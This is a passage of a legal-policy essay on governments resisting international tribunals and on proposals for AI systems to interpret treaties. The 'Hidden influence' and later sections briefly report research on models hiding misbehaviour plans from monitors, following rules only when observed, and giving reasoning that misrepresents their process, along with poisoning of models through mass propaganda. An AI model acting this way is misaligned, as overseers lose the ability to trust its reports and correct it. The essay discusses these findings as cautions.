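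Britain led the first organised campaign against the European Court of Human Rights. Its ministers objected to rulings on prisoners' right to vote and on the deportation of a terrorism suspect, and Helfer's *The Burdens and Benefits of Brighton* describes "vociferous protests" before governments met in Brighton in April 2012. *Draft declaration on British ECHR reform plans leaked* (Buyse, 2012) reported that a British draft, leaked that February, would have added the principles of subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation to the text of the Convention. Subsidiarity means that national authorities have the main responsibility for protecting rights, and the margin of appreciation is the latitude that the Court allows governments when it reviews their choices.

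According to Elliott's *The Brighton Declaration* (2012), the final declaration differed significantly from that draft. Governments then added both principles to the Convention's preamble through Protocol 15, which opened for signature in 2013 and came into force in August 2021, nine years after the declaration. The new passage, as quoted in eucrim's *Protocol No. 15 to the ECHR Enters into Force*, gives governments a margin of appreciation "subject to the supervisory jurisdiction" of the Court, so the Court still decides how wide that margin is.

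The campaign may still have affected the Court's behaviour. ECHR Blog's *An Exceptional Ministerial Conference on the ECHR and ‘Migration Challenges’* (2025) covers the declarations that governments adopted at five conferences between 2010 and 2018. More than half of the reforms proposed in them failed, mainly because the Court opposed them, but the Court did issue fewer urgent orders and put more emphasis on subsidiarity. Øyvind Stiansen and Erik Voeten's *Backlash and Judicial Restraint* (2020) found that the Court became more restrained towards established democracies as they criticised it.

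The next campaign was about migration. On 22 May 2025 the leaders of Denmark, Italy, Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland published an open letter. They wanted more freedom to expel foreigners who had committed crimes, to keep track of those they could not expel, and to respond when hostile states sent migrants across their borders. ECHR Blog's *Nine States Call for 'Open-Minded Conversation' on ECHR and Migration* (2025) notes that the letter was addressed to nobody in particular, though it was plainly aimed at the European Court of Human Rights.

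The Court replied that only 1.5 per cent of its pending cases concerned immigration, and that over ten years it had found violations in about 6 per cent of immigration applications. These figures weaken the claim that the Court routinely stops deportations, but they do not settle it, because officials and national judges may drop a deportation when they expect the Court to forbid it.

Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, suggested adding an "interpretation protocol" to the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Dutch government wanted a declaration with interpretative status. Neither proposal was adopted. In December 2025, 27 governments set out their demands in a *Joint Statement to the Conference of Ministers of Justice* (2025). All 46 Council of Europe members then adopted the Chişinău Declaration on 15 May 2026. EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation*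 reproduces the declaration.

| Subject | What 27 governments asked for | What all 46 agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Inhuman or degrading treatment (Article 3) | The Court should confine the term to the most serious cases | The ban is absolute, and the threshold must remain "high and constant" |
| Family life of foreign offenders (Article 8) | More weight on the crime and less on the offender's ties | National authorities do the weighing, and the Court needs strong reasons to overrule them |
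| Asylum and returns through other countries | The Convention should not prevent such agreements | Governments may pursue them within their Convention obligations |
| Migrants sent by a hostile state | The Court should take account of the abuse | Context matters, and governments look forward to guidance from the Court |

The Chisinau Declaration also recognises that the European Court of Human Rights "authoritatively interprets the Convention" and that governments must obey its judgments. *Soft Words, Hard Borders* (Jha, 2026) says the declaration changes nothing in strictly legal terms, but that governments hoped to influence how the Court interprets the Convention. BIICL's *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration* predicts that governments will cite the declaration when they defend cases.

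The Court gave its guidance six months later, on 24 November 2026. In 2021 and 2022 Belarus had encouraged or forced migrants to cross into Poland, Latvia and Lithuania to destabilise those countries. Afghans, Iraqi Kurds and Cubans whom the three countries had sent back complained to the Court. Under its earlier case law, a government that sends asylum seekers to another country without examining their claims must check that they can apply for asylum there. The Court held that this check is unnecessary when the other country is itself exploiting the migrants.

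According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026), governments must still identify people who are evidently vulnerable, for example because of age or illness, and people with a specific basis for claiming that they face an immediate threat to life or a risk of serious ill-treatment. The Court unanimously found violations concerning one Afghan, whose removal it had already forbidden by an urgent order, and the Kurdish children and the relatives with them. By eleven votes to six, it found none concerning the Cubans. Lithuania itself had granted the Cubans refugee status in 2023, as Heri (2026) notes in *On Instrumentalizing Migration*.

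Governments got much of what they wanted. According to *A Passive Trap* (Zaruchas, 2026), the Court limited its jurisdiction over people whom Polish guards had kept from crossing the border, with four judges dissenting. But it defined the exploitation of migrants slightly more narrowly than the declaration had, and kept Article 3 absolute.

It is hard to tell how much the political pressure contributed. The migrants had applied to the Court years before the letter, and in 2020 it had ruled for Spain in a case about migrants who stormed a border fence. A court under no such pressure might have reached the same result.

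The judgments did not end the British campaign to leave the Convention. Self (2026), in *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*, reports that three days later Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, made a commitment to leave compulsory for her party's candidates. The British public was against leaving by 46 per cent to 29 in a poll published as YouGov's *What do Britons really think about leaving the ECHR?*

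### Agents and trustees

One common theory treats an international court as an agent. Governments delegate a task to it and keep some means of control, such as appointments, budgets or the power to rewrite its mandate. The theory predicts that judges will avoid rulings that governments are able and willing to punish. It also predicts that a court that answers to many governments will have more freedom, because those that like a ruling will protect the court from the rest.

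Karen Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, argues that international judges are usually closer to trustees than agents. Governments choose them for their professional reputation and authorise them to use their own judgement on behalf of others. Such judges care about getting the law right and what lawyers think of them, so threats to their jobs should have little effect. Alter therefore expects governments to concentrate on persuasion, arguing in public that a ruling is wrong or illegitimate.

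The Appellate Body's members behaved more like trustees. They extended the ban on zeroing to targeted dumping in 2016, the year the United States refused one of them a second term. The SADC judges protested publicly when they had little to gain. The agent theory better explains the governments' behavior. They could not change the judges' minds, so they used the controls they had, and in two of the four cases those controls were strong enough to close the tribunal. The European Court fits either theory, since either a nervous agent or a trustee persuaded by good arguments could have written its November 2026 judgments.

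Scholars also disagree about whether independence makes a tribunal more useful. In *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005), Eric Posner and John Yoo argue that tribunals work best when they depend on the states that use them. Arbitrators picked by two governments for one dispute want to be chosen again, so they have a reason to find an answer that both can accept. Permanent judges may serve their own ideals or the interests of other states, and governments will then ignore or abandon the court. Posner and Yoo make an exception for European courts, whose effectiveness they attribute to Europe's unusual political unity.

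Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter (2005) reply to Posner and Yoo in *Why States Create International Tribunals* that governments want independent judges because independence makes governments' promises believable. A government that could control the judge could also escape its commitments, so its partners would offer less in return. They call the usual arrangement "constrained independence", in which judges decide cases freely but governments keep legal and political ways of signalling that a court has gone too far. They also criticise Posner and Yoo's choice of tribunals and measures of success.

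The Appellate Body supports Posner and Yoo's argument, since it was a permanent tribunal that the WTO's most powerful member abandoned. The NAFTA case is harder for them to explain. The Pope & Talbot arbitrators were temporary and the disputing parties had a say in choosing them, yet their interpretation provoked all three governments. This is partly because one of the parties was a company, so arbitrators who wanted more work did not have to please only governments. Europe's political unity is also a weak explanation for the Strasbourg court's survival, since its member states include Azerbaijan and Turkey.

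Helfer and Slaughter's theory fits NAFTA and Strasbourg well. At the WTO, the only effective way governments found to constrain the tribunal was to disable it. The theory would therefore predict trouble where governments have no workable option between complaining about a court and shutting it down.

### The judicial trilemma

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that an international court can have in full at most two of three things that governments may want from it. Independence means that judges can decide without fear of punishment. Accountability means that judges answer to governments, chiefly because governments decide whether to reappoint them. Transparency means that outsiders can see how each judge voted.

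If judges publish their votes and need a government's support for a second term, the government can see who ruled against it and refuse to reappoint them, so they are not independent. A court's designers can protect them by making terms non-renewable, which reduces accountability, or by keeping votes secret, which reduces transparency.

Judges on the European Court of Human Rights serve non-renewable nine-year terms and publish signed dissents, so governments can see how they voted but cannot hold them accountable through reappointment. Before 2010, the judges served renewable six-year terms, and governments could reward or punish them for their votes. Appellate Body members also had renewable terms, but the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding required their individual opinions to be anonymous. Anonymity was supposed to protect their independence, yet the United States still refused Seung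 Wha Chang a second term.

A single non-renewable term would have prevented that refusal to reappoint, but not the blockade, which did not depend on how anyone had voted. The trilemma is about pressure on individual judges, whereas in both closures governments left seats empty, which works against any court whose members have fixed terms.

### When a court should fill gaps

Giovanni Maggi and Robert Staiger's *The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements* (2011) uses an economic model to examine how much governments should let a court do. In the model, governments can leave an importing country free to act where the agreement is silent, impose a rigid rule, or let a court decide what would have been best for both sides. The court has imperfect information about the facts and makes mistakes.

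A simplified version shows the trade-off. Let *p* be the share of situations in which open trade is better for the two countries together. If the importer restricts trade in such a situation, they jointly lose *B*. If a rule blocks a restriction that would have been better for them, they jointly lose *C*. A court that fills the gap gets a share *e* of all cases wrong.

| Arrangement | Average joint loss | With *p* = 0.6, *B* = 10, *C* = 5 |
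|---|---|---|
| Silence leaves the importer free | *pB* | 6 |
| Rigid ban on restrictions | (1 − *p*)*C* | 2 |
| Court fills the gap | *e*(*pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*) | 8*e* |

With these numbers, the court does better than a rigid ban only if it is wrong in fewer than a quarter of cases. A court that decided by coin toss would produce an expected loss of 4, twice that of the ban. Maggi and Staiger's full model also covers vague wording and settlements between governments, but it leads to a similar conclusion, that governments should give a court an active role when its information is accurate enough and otherwise restrict it to enforcing what they wrote.

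The NAFTA ministers' decision is consistent with this. A new group of arbitrators decided each claim, early awards conflicted, and governments responded by narrowing a vague standard. The model fits the WTO dispute less well because it measures the joint benefit. A court can make good decisions for the parties as a group while one government keeps losing, and that government may try to close it. The model also requires the parties to know roughly how often the court errs. In the zeroing dispute they disagreed about which rulings were errors, and no one could have measured *e* without first settling the legal question.

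### Comparing the four tribunals

| | Appellate Body | SADC Tribunal | NAFTA arbitrators | European Court of Human Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | One state disabled it | Members closed it together | Governments overrode an interpretation and claims continued | Pressure and some restraint, no closure |
| Ease of override | Consensus needed in practice | Possible if heads of state agreed | Three ministers could act at once | Every state must ratify an amendment |
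| Parties | More than 160 | 15, one of them suspended | 3 | 46 |
| Appointments | One state can block them | Heads of state choose | Parties choose for each case, and an outside official fills any gap | A parliamentary assembly elects by majority |
| Cost of exit | Loss of protection against tariffs and discrimination | Isolation in the region | Loss of preferential trade | Conflict with European partners |
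| Domestic allies of the tribunal | Few in the United States | Lawyers and courts in South Africa, few in Zimbabwe | Investors and their lawyers | National courts, lawyers and rights groups |
| Aggrieved states | The largest economy | A small economy with influential friends | All three governments | Mostly small and medium-sized states, with Britain and Italy |
| Who gained from the disputed rulings | Other governments | Farmers | Companies | Individuals, many of them migrants or prisoners |

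The tribunals that closed differ most clearly from those that survived in who controlled appointments. Governments disabled the WTO and SADC tribunals, whose seats they could leave empty. An assembly of national parliamentarians elects the Strasbourg judges by majority vote, so one hostile government cannot block an election. Under NAFTA, an official at the World Bank's arbitration centre could name an arbitrator if a government failed to do so. Appointment rules explain less about SADC than about the WTO, because the southern African leaders agreed with one another and could have closed their tribunal some other way even if its judges had served for life.

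An easy override probably helps a tribunal survive, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The NAFTA governments corrected one interpretation and kept the system. The European Court of Human Rights has survived even though amending its Convention takes years. The SADC leaders could rewrite their tribunal's protocol, and they used that power to bar claims by the people who had been suing them.

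Who gains from a ruling also seems to matter. When private claimants win, governments share an interest in limiting the tribunal and may easily agree to do so. Such agreement led to a narrow correction in North America and the closure of a tribunal in southern Africa. When other governments win, as at the WTO, they will defend the ruling, so the loser has to act alone. Strasbourg lies between the two, because individuals win there but only 27 of the 46 governments called for a change of direction.

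Domestic support is the most likely explanation for the European Court's resilience. National judges apply the Convention every day, so a government that leaves it or defies the Court faces opposition at home as well as abroad. The Appellate Body had no comparable support in the United States. Support from abroad came too late for the SADC Tribunal.

Neither the number of parties nor how much a state would lose by leaving shows a clear pattern. Leaving would have meant giving up a lot in all four cases, which may be why governments attacked the tribunals from inside. The power of the aggrieved state matters less than the American example suggests. Zimbabwe was poor and diplomatically isolated from the West, but its neighbours gave it what it wanted. However, a state that acts alone probably needs to be strong enough to withstand years of criticism, as the United States was.

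Four cases with eight differences between them cannot establish any of this, because many combinations of factors would fit the same four outcomes. The outcomes are partly a matter of judgement. Someone who regards the November 2026 judgments as a surrender would count the attack on Strasbourg as successful. This section also covers only tribunals that governments quarrelled with, which may make conflict look more common than it is.

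A comparison of more similar courts gives some support to the point about allies. In *Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa*, Karen Alter, James Gathii (whose appointment to the Appellate Body the United States had opposed) and Laurence Helfer (2016) studied three regional courts that had angered a member government. In West Africa, the Gambia tried to restrict the court's power to hear human rights cases, and the other governments refused. In East Africa, Kenya got new grounds for removing judges and an extra level of appeal, but the court stayed open. In Southern Africa, the SADC governments closed their court. The three scholars attribute much of the difference to whether regional officials, lawyers and civil society groups had the time and the formal opportunity to oppose the changes. The study covers only three courts, though, and the governments may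 have differed in how badly they wanted to win.

A better test would include every international court, even those governments seldom use, and would record each court's appointment rules and override powers before any conflict began. Even then, a court that avoided conflict by never ruling against an important state would count as a survivor.

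## Proposals and trials that give AI the interpreter's role

The tribunals that states resisted were all made up of people. Some lawyers and AI researchers now propose that AI systems do part of a tribunal's work, and an American arbitration institution already offers such a system to private companies. These arrangements differ most in who makes the final decision.

| Arrangement | What the AI system does | Who has the last word | Stage |
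|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated award | Predicts an outcome from one party's documents | Nobody, since it binds no one | On offer |
| AI arbitrator for construction disputes | Drafts an award | The human arbitrator who signs it | On offer since November 2025 |
| Prediction of a missing contract term | Gives a judge evidence of what the parties wanted | The judge | Experiment |
| Treaty-following agents | Refuse to act in ways that would breach a treaty | A human tribunal, if the states create one | Proposal |
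| AI systems that preserve an agreement | Apply and enforce its original meaning | The AI systems | Theoretical argument |

### An AI system drafts the award and a person signs it

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit, has run private arbitrations since 1926. According to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the Association's AI arbitrator handles construction disputes between two parties who argue entirely in documents. This means nobody has to judge whether a witness is telling the truth. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the Association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards.

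The American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* describes a system that summarises a case from the documents the parties submit. The parties check the summary and comment on it, and a human arbitrator reads the summary and comments before confirming the structure of the award. The arbitrator then reviews the system's legal reasoning and draft award, revises them if necessary and signs the award.

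Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. The Association claims savings of at least 20 to 25 per cent in time and 35 to 45 per cent in cost compared with ordinary documents-only arbitration. Those figures could only be forecasts, because there were no awards to measure.

Another law firm, Travers Smith, suggests that parties would want to know whether human arbitrators confirm or overturn the system's decisions. The rate at which they overturn them would help show who decides in practice, but it could mislead, because an arbitrator who signs every draft unchanged may have checked each one and found it correct, or may have stopped checking. The Association could tell these cases apart by asking arbitrators to decide some cases before they see the draft.

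The signature also helps make the award enforceable in court. A legal scholar quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* doubts that American arbitration law would let courts enforce an award that no human had approved.

On 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award by a sole arbitrator who had used an AI tool without checking its output. The tool had invented every legal citation in the award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning, and says the court would let AI assist an arbitrator but not drive the decision. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* describes the question more narrowly, as whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties chose. On that view, two companies that expressly chose an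 AI arbitrator would have a better case for keeping their award, but the court did not have to decide that.

A construction award binds two companies. If the AI system misreads a clause, one of them loses money, but other arbitrators do not have to repeat the mistake. The Appellate Body's readings, by contrast, affected every WTO member.

### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that each state build its AI agents to follow instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. These agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own after an instruction in ordinary language. The proposal is meant to give governments a way to make promises about their agents. A government cannot easily check what another government orders its agents to do, and inspecting those orders might also reveal secrets.

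The idea extends "law-following AI", which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) define as agents that refuse illegal orders and do not use illegal means to carry out legal ones (*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

Suppose two governments sign a treaty that bars their AI agents from entering each other's critical infrastructure networks. An official tells an agent to copy files from a company that maintains software for the other country's power grid. The agent refuses if it concludes that the company's network counts as critical infrastructure. It would be interpreting the treaty before acting, whereas a WTO panel rules on a duty after a government has imposed it.

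Formally, the agent's reading would govern only its own behaviour. Maas and Olasunkanmi treat it as an internal compliance mechanism that does not bind other states. In practice, the reading could still be final for the order the agent has been given. If the agent wrongly refuses, its government loses an option the treaty allowed, and if it wrongly goes ahead, the other government can only complain afterwards.

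Maas and Olasunkanmi would hold the state that deployed the agent responsible for any breach. They rely on the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which also featured in the dispute over public bodies. They argue that a state that instructs an agent, supplies its computing power and can switch it off has enough control to answer for its acts.

The agent could apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation. It would consider the usual meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose, along with later agreements between the parties, their practice under the treaty and other international law that binds them. If the meaning remained unclear or the result was absurd, it could consult the negotiating records. The Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, so it does not expressly exclude AI systems. But it calls for interpretation "in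 good faith", which may require a state of mind. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that this could make the rules harder for an agent to apply but would not disqualify it.

They expect more trouble with evidence. Negotiating records are often scattered or closed to the public, and anyone can publish false accounts of what states do. They cite 2025 studies of the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time. A government could use the same method to plant false evidence of how states apply a treaty. Restricting agents to an authenticated record could protect against this, but the parties would have to agree on who authenticates it.

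The duty to consider other international law could also make an agent search through a huge number of rules, some of which conflict. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest limiting how thorough the search must be, drafting treaties that leave fewer questions open, or having the agent consult one other body of law at a time and stop when it finds guidance. The last suggestion is risky because an agent that started with trade law might reach a different answer from one that started with human rights law.

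A more basic problem is that governments want lawyers who take their side. When a treaty supports several readings, a government's lawyer looks for a defensible one that favours the client, instead of looking for the best one as a neutral judge would. Maas and Olasunkanmi think states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests, and suggest that the parties might tolerate minor differences in how their agents apply a treaty.

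The zeroing dispute shows that such differences can be large. An American agent calculating duties in a yearly review could have found a respectable argument for zeroing, and a Japanese agent one against it. Both would have been following the treaty as they read it, but their governments would have been no closer to agreeing on the duty.

### Special rules and a human tribunal

States could reduce these disagreements by writing their own rules of interpretation into the treaty. The Vienna Convention lets the parties give a term a special meaning, so they could define "self-replication" and other phrases that have no settled legal meaning. Because AI agents can search very long documents, the treaty could also be far more detailed than usual, with separate obligations even for individual military bases or data centres. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that negotiators may lack the time to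 write such a text or fail to agree on it, and that the extra length can create new contradictions.

They also suggest telling agents to rely mainly on how other treaty-following agents have applied the treaty. This would make the agents' readings converge and make planted evidence less useful. But if the first agents misread a clause, later ones would treat the misreading as established practice. Maas and Olasunkanmi advise human lawyers to limit their use of AI partly to avoid such self-reinforcing loops.

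No text can cover every situation, so the proposal would also let states create a human court or arbitral body. This tribunal would rule on incidents and could decide hypothetical cases in advance. AI agents would follow its rulings and, once enough rulings existed, could answer new questions themselves. When the law was unclear, an agent could also predict how the tribunal would rule.

This would give humans the last word, but it would also bring back the problem of controlling a tribunal. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention that the Appellate Body acquired a large interpretive role even though the WTO agreement reserved such a role for the members, and they treat the later conflict as a warning about poor design. They accept that a tribunal could drift so far from what the parties wanted that states would leave the treaty. In favour of a tribunal, they argue that it can change its mind, whereas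 agents tied to a single text might apply the assumptions of the year negotiators wrote it.

The other governments would also need proof that an agent follows the treaty. They could check that nobody had altered an approved model, or have a certified outside system audit random samples of the agent's legal judgements. New versions of a model would need checking too. In 2025 Maas and Olasunkanmi intended the scheme for more capable agents because they considered existing ones too brittle. They would still leave the final say on interpretation to independent human experts.

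### Holding an agreement to its original meaning

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider a more permanent arrangement, an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do). They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its founders' aims for millions of years. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors read the founding texts differently, whereas an AI system can be copied exactly and error-correcting storage can keep the copies intact.

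An institution of this kind could enforce a treaty as its founders understood it, and nobody could override its readings. This depends on developers being able to make AI systems reliably pursue a given aim. Making an agent reliably do what its user intended is a simpler task, and O'Keefe and colleagues describe even that as unsolved.

An exact record of what each delegation meant would also have done little to resolve the WTO's main disputes. Governments disagreed about zeroing when they negotiated the Anti-Dumping Agreement, and the record would have shown that disagreement. An AI system that had to decide a case would still have had to choose between their positions.

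### What experiments have measured

In an experiment published in 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and how sympathetic the defendant appeared. The defendant's character influenced the judges, but precedent had no detectable effect. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant appeared.

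Most people would prefer a judge who is not swayed by a defendant's charm. Whether a judge should follow precedent is harder to assess. In *Stainless Steel*, a model with GPT-4o's habits would probably have followed the Appellate Body's earlier rulings on zeroing, as Mexico wanted, but that would not show that those rulings were correct.

More recent research tests whether models can find the right answer. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts and hid a term the parties had negotiated, usually one about a particular event. They then described a situation in which the term would matter and asked people and language models to predict what it had provided.

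| Reader | Hidden terms predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Chance | About a quarter |
| Lay people | About half |
| Law students | Slightly more than lay people |
| Experienced lawyers | 59 per cent |
| Language models | 88 per cent |

The models also did well on more than a hundred other contracts. When Arbel and Hoffman changed other terms in a contract to favour a different party, the models' predictions changed accordingly. Accuracy fell when the researchers withheld the contract. The predictions therefore depended on the text as well as on general knowledge of business deals.

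Arbel and Hoffman could measure an error rate because they knew what the parties had signed. Maggi and Staiger's economic model depends on such a rate, and WTO members never had one.

There are two reasons to expect lower accuracy on treaties. First, Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and only a third from the wording of the particular contract. Models can learn such expectations from many construction and sales contracts, but there is only one Anti-Dumping Agreement. Second, the models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual, though this was still better than any group of people did on such terms. States often write unusual terms, because each one is a compromise between particular governments.

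The experiment also covers only questions that the parties had settled. Arbel and Hoffman argue that models could probably recover many terms the parties never wrote, but they exclude cases where the parties deliberately disagreed. Treaty negotiators often leave a term vague because they disagree, so there may be no hidden agreement to recover.

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can at least measure whether models agree with one another. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies how models apply the kind of written principles that AI companies use to train them. It begins with an old model, GPT-4, asked to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. When passengers mentioned a lockdown against a deadly virus,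 the model locked a couple inside for their own safety. It later let them out on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm.

For their main test, He and colleagues used 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had a panel of models judge whether rules had been followed. They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the panel answers yes and the rest no, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0 when all the models agree, about 0.47 when they split nine to one and 1 when they split evenly.

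Rewriting ambiguous rules, as a legislature might, significantly reduced the disagreement. So did telling the models which method of interpretation to use, much as courts use established canons for reading statutes.

Both remedies would be harder to apply to a treaty. Rewriting a rule to make it clearer may also change it, as the Pope & Talbot arbitrators suspected when the NAFTA ministers reinterpreted their agreement. The method of interpretation can also decide the case. Models told that states may do whatever the text does not forbid would tend to allow zeroing, and models told to count every sale unless the text provides an exception would tend to prohibit it. If all the models on a panel agreed, the entropy would be 0 under either instruction, so it would not show which instruction was right.

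O'Keefe and colleagues warn that legal tests of AI have other weaknesses. Test questions can leak into later models' training data, and there is often no objective standard for a good legal argument. Results also go out of date quickly. In 2022 the best grade GPT-3.5 got in law school exams was a B, but three years later OpenAI's o3 got several A+ grades.

### Sensitivity to wording

One objection is that a model's answer can change with the wording of the question. Arbel and Hoffman quote the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, who found models' legal judgements "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model". They reply that in their own experiments, differently trained models kept giving the same answer to differently worded prompts.

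Both findings may be right, because the tasks differ. The rest of a contract contains clues to a hidden term, and those clues may lead different models to the same answer. There may be no such clues to a disputed legal meaning. For example, a government could ask whether the Anti-Dumping Agreement permits zeroing or whether it prohibits it. The agreement mentions neither, so a model may interpret that silence differently depending on which question it is asked. The parties to a treaty would therefore have to agree on the wording of the question as well as the model.

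Arbel and Hoffman suggest that contracts include "Choice of Model" clauses to limit how courts use AI predictions. Naming the model in advance would stop each side from searching for one that agrees with it after a dispute begins. This would work best for short-term contracts. The WTO agreements are more than thirty years old, and a model named in a treaty of that age would be obsolete by now. Replacing it would mean choosing a new interpreter, and a government that liked the old model's readings would have reason to refuse.

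### Hidden influence

Scholars cited in *Treaty-Following AI* raise another objection, that models may reflect their developers' values and commercial interests. Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that an agent's behaviour depends on its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before any task), the tools it may use and the software that coordinates its steps. They include Maas and Olasunkanmi's proposal among eleven frameworks that they think define AI agents inaccurately. If Osmond and Jego are right about how agents work, a government could also influence an agent's legal readings by changing its system prompt, even if the model itself passed inspection.

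Human tribunals have hidden influences too. The Appellate Body's staff regularly drafted its reports, and governments could not see how much the members changed the drafts. An advantage of an AI system is that the parties could test it on thousands of invented disputes before accepting it. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could keep testing AI agents until all of them accepted the agents' answers, even if they could not trace how the agents reached those answers.

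Such testing covers only the questions someone thinks to ask. Few negotiators in 1994 would have thought to test what "public body" meant for Chinese steel mills. An agent might also follow the treaty only while it is being observed. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which researchers penalised models when their written reasoning openly showed plans to misbehave, and the models learned to hide the plans. They also fear that a skilled enough agent could justify a bad reading so well that human reviewers would miss the flaw.

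### Whether a model interprets at all

Some critics think computational interpretation rests on a misunderstanding. Arbel and Hoffman quote Zachary Catanzaro, who calls it "a category error" because language models manipulate symbols without access to their meaning. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue that no experiment can show that a model's legal interpretation is correct, because no independent record of legal meaning exists to check it against.

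Arbel and Hoffman's results with hidden terms rebut the second argument for one kind of question. When the question is what the parties agreed, the signed contract provides the answer, and the models usually found it. The argument still holds when a judge must decide what a text requires in a situation the parties never settled.

In response to the first argument, Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that nobody can read a human judge's mind either, so states might accept any interpreter that reliably reaches conclusions they consider sound. They acknowledge that people have reason to think a human judge uses legal concepts much as the human drafters did, while the evidence that AI systems do so is mixed. Some models represent physical objects much as people do, but some do simple addition by methods no person would use. In their view, whether this difference matters is partly a political choice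 for states.

The practical answer works better for winners than for losers. A government that loses a case wants to know why, so that it can change its law or show that the ruling was wrong. USTR drew much of its argument about zeroing from the Appellate Body's published reasons, which changed from one report to the next. According to the research that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached an answer. A losing government might then refute every reason in an AI's ruling without addressing what actually produced the result. O'Keefe and colleagues note that human judges' opinions also often intentionally omit parts of the reasoning behind them. But other judges on the same case can object, as the dissenter in *US – Washing Machines* did.

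### What remains untested

None of these trials or experiments involved a live interstate dispute. The AI arbitrator handles construction cases, the contract experiment used terms that the parties had already agreed, and nobody had to obey the models in the research studies. In a dispute between states, each government would employ skilled lawyers to find the arguments and phrasing that moved the model in its favour.

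Researchers could give several models the submissions in a pending arbitration and seal their answers before the arbitrators rule. Old WTO cases would make a poor test, because current models have probably learned from the rulings and the commentary on them. Researchers could repeat the test with differently worded questions and with the French and Spanish texts of the WTO agreements, which are as authoritative as the English one. The *Washing Machines* dissenter relied partly on the French wording. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open whether several official languages would make agents' readings more or less stable.

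Arbel and Hoffman also suggest that their method could work for treaties. Researchers could remove a negotiated clause from a treaty's text, preferably one too recent for the models to have seen, and check whether models recover it. This would measure accuracy where governments had agreed on something. Where they had not agreed, a sealed trial on a pending case would show whether models agree with one another and with the arbitrators. Neither experiment would test whether a government would change its law because an AI system had ruled against it.

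## What the WTO case predicts for an AI system with the final word

No government has yet had to obey an AI system's reading of a treaty, so the best guide to how governments would react is how they have treated human interpreters. This section assumes that no human body can in practice correct the AI system's readings. It also assumes that the system is competent, meaning that a good trade lawyer would usually find its readings defensible, because an incompetent system would fail for simpler reasons.

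### Which American complaints would carry over

| American complaint | With an AI interpreter | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late reports | Fades | The system can answer within hours |
| Members who stay on after their terms | Changes form | Governments argue over who updates, retrains, hosts or replaces the model |
| Review of facts and national law | Persists | Someone must still decide what a national statute means |
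| Rulings the dispute did not need | Fades in disputes, returns in testing | Operators can confine the system to the question asked, but every test case produces an advisory opinion |
| Precedent | May worsen | One model repeats its reading in every dispute |
| Gap-filling | Persists | The text is still incomplete |
| Rule by unelected people in Geneva | At least as strong | Nobody elected the machine either |
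| Litigation in place of negotiation | May worsen | Cheap rulings encourage more complaints |

Late rulings are the easiest complaint for an AI system to fix. The Appellate Body's defenders, whose case Hart and Murrill summarise, pointed to its lack of resources, and a model that can read a whole case file in minutes would not have that problem. Disputes would still take a long time, because governments would need months to write their submissions and sometimes years to change their laws. Colombia took more than three years to comply with an award that the arbitrators had issued in 74 days.

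Speed could also aggravate another American grievance, that governments sought through lawsuits what, in Robert Lighthizer's words, "they could never get at the negotiating table". Testimony to the Senate Finance Committee (2020), which quoted his complaint, counted nearly 600 requests for consultations since the WTO began. If a ruling costs almost nothing, a government has less reason to drop a doubtful claim, and more of the questions that negotiators left open would reach the interpreter.

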